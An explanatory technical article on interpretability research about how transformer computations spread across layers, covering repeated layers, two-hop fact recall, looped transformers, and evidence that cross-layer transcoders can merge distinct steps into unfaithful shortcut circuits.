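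Repeating layers can improve a model's performance. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports modest but consistent gains from running a block of layers again in models that weren't trained for it. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), repeating layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3-8B raised its accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. These layers must be able to use their own output as input, which suggests that the middle of the network keeps information in a fairly stable format. The second result comes from one model and one benchmark, and neither shows that the layers do the same work in an ordinary run.

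### Features that stay in the stream

A stable format would make it easier to recognize a feature from one layer to the next. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) introduced a simple check for such features. It trains one SAE on residual stream vectors from every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. All layers share one dictionary, so an analyst can see directly which layers a latent is active in. Another approach trains a separate SAE for each layer and matches their latents afterwards. *fmxcoders* cites work of both kinds as evidence that some features keep nearly the same direction over many consecutive layers.

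We would expect this if one layer writes a feature and the residual stream carries it onward. But the same direction would also appear if later layers kept adding to the feature, so the analyst needs to check how the feature's strength changes across layers and which layers write it. A multi-layer SAE gives each latent only one direction. If a feature's direction drifts across layers, as Lindsey and colleagues found with crosscoders, the SAE may split the feature into several latents.

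Crosscoders allow for drift but don't show how a feature formed. Shi and colleagues point out that latents with large weights at most layers could represent features that several layers build jointly, or ones that a single layer forms and later layers amplify. The fact that a standard crosscoder latent depends on only about two layers doesn't resolve this either.

*ReSAE* (2026) goes further and removes the carried information before training. For each pair of consecutive layers it analyzes, it fits a linear prediction of the later stream vector from the earlier one, then trains an SAE on what is left:

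$$r=h^{\text{later}}-\left(A\,h^{\text{earlier}}+c\right).$$

A feature that merely persists should mostly disappear from $r$, so the analyst doesn't find it again at every layer. But the subtraction can also remove what a layer has newly computed. In the question detector, the stream contains $0.6v$ after layer 4 and $1.0v$ after layer 6. If layer 6 always adds its share when layer 4 has, $A$ can predict the later value exactly by multiplying the component along $v$ by $5/3$, which leaves none of layer 6's contribution in $r$. The method therefore works better for features that persist than for features that several layers build.

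Features don't always persist unchanged from layer to layer. Csordás and colleagues compared the direction of each layer's contribution with that of the residual stream it was added to. A similar direction suggests that the layer strengthens what is already there, and an opposite direction suggests that it erases something. In Llama 3.1 70B, a short run of early layers mostly strengthened the stream, the rest of the first half mostly erased from it, and the second half strengthened it again. A single number per layer can't show which features changed, but this result is a reason not to assume that whatever an early layer writes will survive to the middle layers.

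### Later components that compensate

Deleting a component can mislead about what depends on it, because the rest of the network may change in response. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer in a model recalling a fact increased the effect of another attention layer. Earlier work on GPT-2 Small had found similar "backup heads".

A researcher can measure such self-repair by comparing a head's direct contribution with the effect of removing it. Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the score of the correct token. If removing it lowers the score by only 1.2, later components have made up the other 0.8. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) made this comparison for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete.

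Self-repair can make a backup component look unimportant, because removing it alone changes little while the main component still works. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for attention heads that start to matter once others are removed. It tests the method on GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. The method separated backup heads from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941 to 0.974, depending on what replaced the removed activations. Removing heads one at a time gave an AUROC of 0.603 to 0.753.

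Backup heads are reasonable candidates for computations that a network contains twice, but some of the compensation may come from rescaling instead. Removing a contribution can shorten the residual stream vector, and the normalization before the next step then scales up what remains.

Self-repair also complicates the deletion test for the question detector. If layer 6 compensates for the loss of layer 4's share, it might add $0.9v$ instead of its usual $0.4v$. Layer 6 would then depend on layer 4 without using layer 4's output as an intermediate result. Compensation by other layers may also partly explain why some models still worked after a whole layer was deleted, so their robustness doesn't show that the deleted layer did nothing.

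### When a two-step answer appears

Two-step questions give the clearest reason to expect a computation to span more than one layer, because the second lookup depends on the answer to the first, such as Texas in the Dallas example. Researchers usually call this intermediate answer the bridge entity.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) examined the layers at which six models resolve each step of two-step prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". It used Patchscopes, a method that copies an activation vector into a second prompt, where the model generates a description of what the vector represents. In the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity (John Lennon in this example) first became readable at layer 8.9 on average, and the final answer at layer 13.5. When the model could recall both facts separately but failed to combine them, the averages were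 11.9 and 17.2.

The researchers suspected that in these failures the second lookup came too late, in layers that lacked the necessary fact. To test this, they took a vector from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier one and let the model continue. For 32% to 66% of failures, depending on the model and token, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. This is an upper limit on what the method could fix in practice, because they tried many combinations and checked each against the known answer. Still, it suggests that the early layers often contain a fact that the later layers can't supply.

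On longer chains, the answers to the steps become readable in a less regular order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps. The table shows the average layer at which each step's answer first became readable in Llama 3 8B, for questions that the model answered correctly.

| Steps in the question | First bridge entity, read at the subject | Final answer, read at the last token |
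|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On four-step questions, the final answer appears before the intermediate answers, which a strict chain of lookups can't explain. Liu and colleagues suggest that the early layers recall likely answers by association and that later attention layers select among them. However, the model may not use an answer just because it can be read from the early layers. When Liu and colleagues disturbed the early activations at the last few tokens, GPT-J-6B became much less confident in the right answer, but the effect on Llama 3 8B was far smaller. The early answer may be a guess that weaker models rely on more.

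Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that models used deeper layers for questions with more steps. Their measure averages over the whole network, so it could miss a small circuit. Swapping Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that such circuits exist.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article is "an" because the word after it should be "accountant". Amplifying the features for the planned word made "an" much more likely on examples that the models had got wrong. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed. The features for the planned word therefore act partly through later features that promote the article, forming a multi-step circuit.

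### Facts stored at two depths

A transformer may need to learn the same facts again in a later layer, as with the city-to-country lookup described earlier. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) tested this by measuring how much information small networks had to store.

If each of 1,000 people has 17 relations to others, such as "boss" and "mother", storing every relation once takes about 170,000 bits, because identifying one person out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. Storing each relation twice, once for use as a first step and once for use as a second, takes about 340,000 bits. Memorizing every two-step answer separately, such as the boss of each person's mother, takes about 2.9 million. Earlier work found that transformers can store roughly 2 bits per parameter, so a network's size limits which of these methods it can use.

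Johnston and colleagues trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on questions about fictional people. The amount the networks learned was consistent with them storing each fact twice. Networks that wrote out the intermediate answer first seemed to store each fact only once. The researchers don't consider this evidence conclusive, partly because their networks stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single-step questions.

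The generalization results supported the same conclusion. If a fact appeared in training only as a single-step question, the networks couldn't use it in a two-step one. But the intermediate person was no easier to read with linear probes in networks that seemed to combine facts than in networks that seemed to memorize answers, so probes alone would have given an analyst no reason to think that these networks worked differently.

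*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of an eight-layer model trained on 40,000 invented facts. In training, 5% of the facts appeared on their own but never in a two-step question. The model could eventually answer two-step questions that used one of these facts as the first step, but its accuracy stayed near chance when one was needed as the second step.

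On two-step questions, the model had usually found the bridge entity (the answer to the first step) by layer 5, so the problem was in the upper layers. When the model answers a single-step question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output, so the upper layers never learn to look up that fact themselves. Zhang and colleagues trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, supplied as internal vectors instead of tokens, and two-step accuracy improved substantially.

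A model can fail to combine two facts even when they are stored in the right layers. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) forced a model to store first-step facts in earlier layers than second-step facts, but the model still couldn't combine them without writing out the intermediate answer. A later layer also has to recognize the bridge entity in the form that earlier layers produce. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) found that a model may never learn that an entity it produces as an answer is the same one it receives as input. Adding training examples that map each entity to itself helped models combine facts.

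Current large models still perform poorly on long chains. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with written reasoning switched off, using only facts that the models had learned. They correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions, but at most 12% of questions with four or more steps. When the prompt supplied the facts, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three steps, so much of the difficulty seems to come from recalling the facts.

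Training studies suggest why these chains stay short. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on questions with two, three and four steps. The layers a model needed grew linearly with the number of steps, and the training data it needed grew exponentially. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens barely learned to answer even a very simple two-step question.

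An analyst studying factual recall in one forward pass will therefore seldom have to follow a long chain of steps across layers. But the same lookup may exist in two layers, and someone who finds one copy can't assume the other contains the same facts.

### When layers run more than once

A looped transformer avoids the second copy by running the same layers repeatedly. Suppose it has $p$ layers before the loop, $k$ inside it and $l$ after it, and runs the loop $d$ times. As *LoopCD* (2026) explains, it then has the weights of $p+k+l$ layers but performs the computation of

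$$p+kd+l$$

layers. The model Huginn has two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after it. With 32 passes, its eight layers of weights do the work of 132. The model Ouro instead runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times, according to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026). The extra depth takes time, since each pass has to finish before the next can start.

Zhang and colleagues used this design to fix their eight-layer model, replacing it with a four-layer block that ran twice so that both steps used the same stored facts. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97% on two-step questions whose second fact had appeared only on its own, and to 84% when both facts had appeared only on their own. A Llama-style version scored 74% and 62% on the same two kinds of question in natural language.

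Sharing weights also made the model's internal format more consistent across layers. The cosine similarity between a bridge entity's vectors at layers 1 and 5 was about zero in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped model. The looped model's lookup resembles a function that a program calls twice, whereas the standard model needs something more like two inlined copies.

Looping makes analysis harder because a layer's number no longer identifies a single point in the computation. Layer 5 of Huginn is inside the loop, so "the activations after layer 5" could mean any of 32 vectors. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that the stages of inference often repeat within every pass. In Llama models converted to use a loop, the layers before and after the loop handled the first and last stages, while the loop repeated the middle ones. A layer's position within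 the loop may still indicate the kind of work it does, but not how far the model has got with the problem.

Even the pass number may not be enough to identify what a looped model is computing. *Looped Transformers*, a 2026 survey, describes models that choose the number of passes for each text or even each token. One model, LoopFormer, adjusts each pass according to how much of the planned computation is complete, so the third of four passes may do different work from the third of eight. A probe trained with one setting would need to be tested again with the other.

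## Whether merging layers hides real steps

Researchers can agree on how far computations spread and still disagree about when to describe several layers as one. A good tool should show one feature when several layers build it jointly, but two steps when a later layer transforms an earlier layer's result. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) handles joint construction well, but its training may also favor merging steps that the network performs separately.

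In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic warned that when features can write to many later layers, a causal description based on them probably differs from the model's actual mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues later found a possible example. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt described earlier, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then strengthen each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues concede that the CLT is unfaithful here if the model works this way, but the per-layer graph doesn't prove that it does.

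### A network with two known steps

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Lange and colleagues tested a CLT on a network whose steps they knew, because they had set its weights by hand. The network has two MLP layers, no attention and four inputs, each 1 for true or −1 for false. It computes

$$(a\ \text{XOR}\ b)\ \text{AND}\ (c\ \text{XOR}\ d),$$

which is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons:

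$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\qquad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\qquad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a=1$ and $b=-1$, then $e=1$. If $a=b$, both $e$ and $f$ are zero. The second layer has a single neuron, which combines the results:

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

It equals 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream.

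The team trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features per layer. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT reproduced the outputs of both MLPs perfectly using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of the eight each detected one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote the correct values for both layers. The other four each detected that one pair was equal and cancelled the corresponding first-layer values.

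A single feature can recognize a whole combination because the inputs are so simple. For example,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$$

equals 1 when $a$ and $c$ are 1 and $b$ and $d$ are −1. Changing any input lowers the sum by 2, which makes the feature zero. Three similar features cover the other true combinations, and the four together always add up to $i$ on the 16 inputs. They form a lookup table that goes straight from the inputs to the answer, whereas the network's last neuron reads only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network kept the second step, with second-layer features that read only those four values.

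The CLT failed even though it had to match the output of both layers. Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that predicting the network's state after every step limits how far a transcoder's mechanism can diverge from the network's. For instance, two sorting algorithms whose memory matches after every operation are probably the same. But a CLT can match every state and still skip a step, because it can compute the second state without using the first.

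### Why the penalty favors shortcuts

Ameisen and colleagues' sparsity penalty joins all the decoder vectors that a feature writes into one long vector and uses its length. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length $d$ at each of nine layers. The joined vector has length

$$\sqrt{9d^2}=3d,$$

while the separate lengths add up to $9d$. Writing to eight more layers therefore only triples the length that the penalty counts.

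The full penalty for a feature with activation $a$ and joined decoder $W$ is

$$\lambda\tanh(c\,\lVert W\rVert\,a),$$

where $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings. The tanh function levels off just below 1, which makes the discount larger. If $c\,d\,a=1$, a feature that writes to one layer costs about $0.76\lambda$ and one that writes to nine costs about $0.995\lambda$. Nine single-layer features would cost about $6.9\lambda$. This discount is useful if the nine layers jointly build one feature, but a shortcut past several distinct steps gets the same discount. In CLTs that simply keep a fixed number of the most active features, extra decoder vectors cost nothing at all.

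A lookup table can need many more features than a two-step description. To answer ten questions about the states of 1,000 US cities, a table would need 10,000 features, one for each combination of city and question. A two-step description could use 1,000 features to map cities to states and 500 to map states to answers. The penalty applies only to active features, so it doesn't discourage a large table, but a dictionary of limited size may not have room for one. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts may be infeasible in larger networks. Attention also keeps some steps from being merged, because an early feature can't use information that attention brings in at a later layer.

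This may help explain why the CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku kept Texas as a step between Dallas and Austin. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes, the switch to Sacramento happened in the original model, so CLTs don't always remove intermediate steps.

### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

If CLTs favor shortcuts, early features should account for a disproportionate share of the computation. Lange and colleagues first tested this by training a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, each with 10,000 features per layer and an average of roughly 12 to 15 active. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, which the team trained jointly in an otherwise matched setup, had similar numbers across layers.

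Other groups haven't always seen this pattern. A joint report by researchers from five organizations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, describes CLT training in which the number of features allocated to each layer generally rose with depth, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. The uneven distribution in GPT-2 small may therefore depend on the model or the training method.

The second check used attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B to measure how much of the total contribution to the most likely next token came from features in the first few layers. With per-layer transcoders, the share grew roughly in proportion to depth. With a CLT, nearly all of it came from the first two layers. The text mentions 60 prompts but the figure's caption mentions 45, so it isn't clear how many the result covers.

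Neither check can distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate merge, because a CLT that correctly represents a persistent feature only once also moves the contribution to an early layer. The team acknowledges this and calls the evidence indirect.

The most detailed case concerns the MIT License, a standard software license that Gemma-2-2B has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer transcoders, two groups of late features contribute to this prediction. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Together they favor "sell" over "selling" or "sold". The team found no counterpart to the verb-list group in the CLT. The CLT's features for "sell" connected mainly to features in the first two layers, most of which identified particular tokens or were active almost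 everywhere.

The two graphs suggest different theories of memorization. According to the per-layer graph, the model uses its general knowledge of grammar and adds a small correction for this text, while the CLT graph suggests that it looks up the memorized continuation.

The verb-list features seem to represent something real. They activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a license the team had made up. This shows that these directions can affect the model's prediction, but not that the model normally predicts "sell" through this step. Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT might be right and that the intermediate structure might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

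Shabalin and Piotrowski (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, 2026) offer independent evidence from cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature, they measured how much of its output went to later layers and how closely its reading direction matched that of a real neuron. Features that sent more of their output to later layers tended to match real neurons less closely, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across the layers and models they examined. They suggest that the connections to later layers are unfaithful, though they call the result preliminary. But a feature that neurons in several layers build jointly also wouldn't closely match any one neuron, so legitimate merging could produce some of this correlation.

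### Objections and replies

The project began as a one-week research sprint and did not examine attention. Online commenters raised several objections to its conclusions. One argued that a faithful CLT for the XOR task could use a single layer, since one MLP can compute the whole expression. Lange and colleagues replied that the network they built has two separate steps. A CLT is meant to show researchers how the model solved the task, so perfect reconstruction isn't enough. The reply seems right for their purpose, such as checking whether a model really performs the intermediate calculations in a math problem.

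The same commenter said the license example might show only that this CLT had missed one feature. The reply was that the sparsity penalty makes such misses systematic, and that the team was working on more cases. The toy model supports the claim about incentives, but one example can't show how often real CLTs miss a step.

Another commenter wanted to see inputs on which the CLT and the original network gave different outputs. On this view, a wrong circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. Lange and colleagues liked the proposed test but disagreed with this criterion. Two models could multiply numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, but an explanation of how one works would be wrong about the other.

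### Unfaithful transcoders within one layer

A transcoder can also misrepresent a computation without merging any layers. Olah demonstrates this with a one-layer network that computes the absolute value of each input separately:

$$y_j=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_j).$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns these two operations for each $j$. Olah then made one particular input, $p=[1,1,1,0,0,\ldots]$, appear repeatedly in the training data. Even when $p$ made up only 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that adds

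$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$$

to the output, where $\lambda$ and $b$ here are learned numbers. This feature recognizes $p$ and produces the answer for it directly. The network does nothing special with $p$, so only the transcoder has memorized it.

The incentive is the same as in the XOR model. The ordinary solution needs three active features for $p$, and the memorized one needs only one. Olah found that memorized features form when the training data repeat an input and the penalty favors sparsity. How strongly they form depends on the product of these two factors.

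The real network and the transcoder have different Jacobians. A Jacobian is a matrix that shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the real network, changing $x_2$ affects only $y_2$. In the transcoder, changing $x_2$ near $p$ also affects $y_1$ and $y_3$, because one feature produces all three outputs.

Olah's note is informal and expresses low confidence, but real transcoders show signs of similar problems. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the Jacobians of a per-layer transcoder and the real MLP had a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely matched individual neurons. According to the joint report, attribution graphs for addition contain lookup features for particular combinations of numbers, although other research has found evidence that transformers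 place numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometry.

Per-layer transcoders are therefore an imperfect standard for judging CLTs. When the two give different results, as they do on the license, the analyst has to test the original network.

### When a merge is legitimate

A decompiler that undoes instruction scheduling may bring two operations together only if this doesn't break a data dependence. In the XOR network, $i$ depends on $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, so its neuron can't move into the first layer. The CLT avoids the dependence by recalculating $i$ from the original inputs. A decompiler could do the same by replacing the whole expression with a table of 16 answers. The table would give the same answers as the program on those inputs, but it would hide that the program compares two pairs and then combines the results.

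An analyst can apply the rule to a network by cutting the link between two layers. This is narrower than the deletion test for the question detector because it removes the earlier layer's contribution only from the later layer's input. If the later layer's contribution stays the same, one feature can represent both. In the XOR network, removing the first layer's results from the second layer's input makes $i=\mathrm{ReLU}(0-1)=0$ on every input, so the two steps have to stay separate.

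Lange and colleagues consider this the cleanest test. Deleting a neuron wouldn't be enough, because that can damage either a jointly built feature or a multi-step circuit. The test is harder in a language model, because the layers in between may pass on the same information and the later layer may compensate for what is missing.

Another check is whether the intermediate result has its own subspace, a separate set of directions in the residual stream. In the XOR network, the directions for $e$ to $h$ are perpendicular to the direction for $i$, whereas both parts of the question detector write along $v$. Lange and colleagues call a largely perpendicular intermediate direction unambiguous evidence of a multi-step circuit. That seems too strong, because Lindsey and colleagues found signs that MLPs relay many features along new directions. A shared direction isn't conclusive either, since layer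 6 could read layer 4's $0.6v$ and amplify it. It therefore helps to check whether the two results are active on different inputs, as in the XOR network, where $e$ can be 1 while $i$ is 0.

Unusual inputs provide a third test. The table compares the network's final neuron with the four-feature lookup table described above.

| Inputs | Network | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| $a=1,\ b=-1,\ c=1,\ d=-1$ | 1 | 1 |
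| $a=1,\ b=-1,\ c=1,\ d=1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $a=1.5,\ b=-1.5,\ c=1,\ d=1$ | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, $c$ and $d$ are equal, but the large difference between $a$ and $b$ makes $e=2$, which is enough to activate the final neuron. The lookup table doesn't capture this because it doesn't use $e$. But the network and the table agree whenever all four inputs lie between −1 and 1, including fractions. Tests within that range would never reveal the difference, which supports the point that matching outputs can't establish that two computations use the same steps.

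For language models, an analyst can also change features directly and compare the effects in the original and replacement models, as Ameisen and colleagues did for their local replacement models. One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably in later layers. Larger dictionaries did not help and made the errors in the size of the effects worse. Part of that error may come from holding the network's rescaling steps fixed. The comparison tests the replacement model as a whole, so it can't show which merge caused an error.

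### Proposed repairs

Lange and colleagues thought the most promising repair was to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of joining the vectors. Lindsey and colleagues had already considered both options for crosscoders. They used the sum in their experiments but noted that joining the vectors gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the total number of active features, so joining may be preferable when finding layer-specific features isn't important.

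Hansen tried the sum while training CLTs for Qwen3 models and saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. The tanh function may partly explain this, because it levels off. In the nine-layer example, replacing $3d$ with $9d$ raises the penalty only from $0.995\lambda$ to almost exactly $\lambda$. The sum also produced a wider range of decoder lengths, which made $c$ harder to choose. Hansen suggested adding a separate penalty on decoder lengths, which would avoid the tanh function's ceiling.

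Another proposal is to let each feature write only to a limited window of layers. In an 80-layer model, a five-layer window would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. Lindsey and colleagues tested limited windows in crosscoders and found that the loss changed steadily as the window widened, with no obvious best size. They did not test whether narrower windows preserved more steps. A window wouldn't help with the XOR network, whose two steps are in neighboring layers.

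The joint report describes tests of CLTs that share some weights across layers. One version performed about as well as an ordinary CLT with the same number of parameters, but only after the researchers added a direct linear connection from input to output. The tests measured reconstruction and replacement scores, so they don't show whether the weight-sharing designs are more faithful. The report's open questions include what cross-layer connections correspond to in the original model.

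Training could also encourage features to follow real neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized a per-layer transcoder's features to the reading directions of neurons. After training, 92% of the features still resembled a neuron, compared with 11% after random initialization, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. This result covers one layer of one model, and a CLT feature with a reading direction like a neuron's could still write a shortcut to later layers.

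As a fix, Olah proposes penalizing differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's. In the absolute-value model, this penalty removed the memorized feature, though some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah warns that a transcoder might learn to manipulate its Jacobian, and that an exact match may not be desirable, because superposition adds small effects that a clean explanation should leave out.

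The same penalty, applied to each layer of a CLT, would catch the XOR shortcut, because the real second layer responds to changes in $e$ and the CLT's version does not. But it would also penalize a legitimate merge. In the question detector, the real layer 6 responds to changes in its input, while a merged feature has already read its input at layer 4. Lange and colleagues suspect that a CLT can't both merge features efficiently and reliably preserve every step. As of November 2026, Barez and colleagues listed reliable detection of unfaithful CLT explanations as an open question, so analysts have to test important merges individually.
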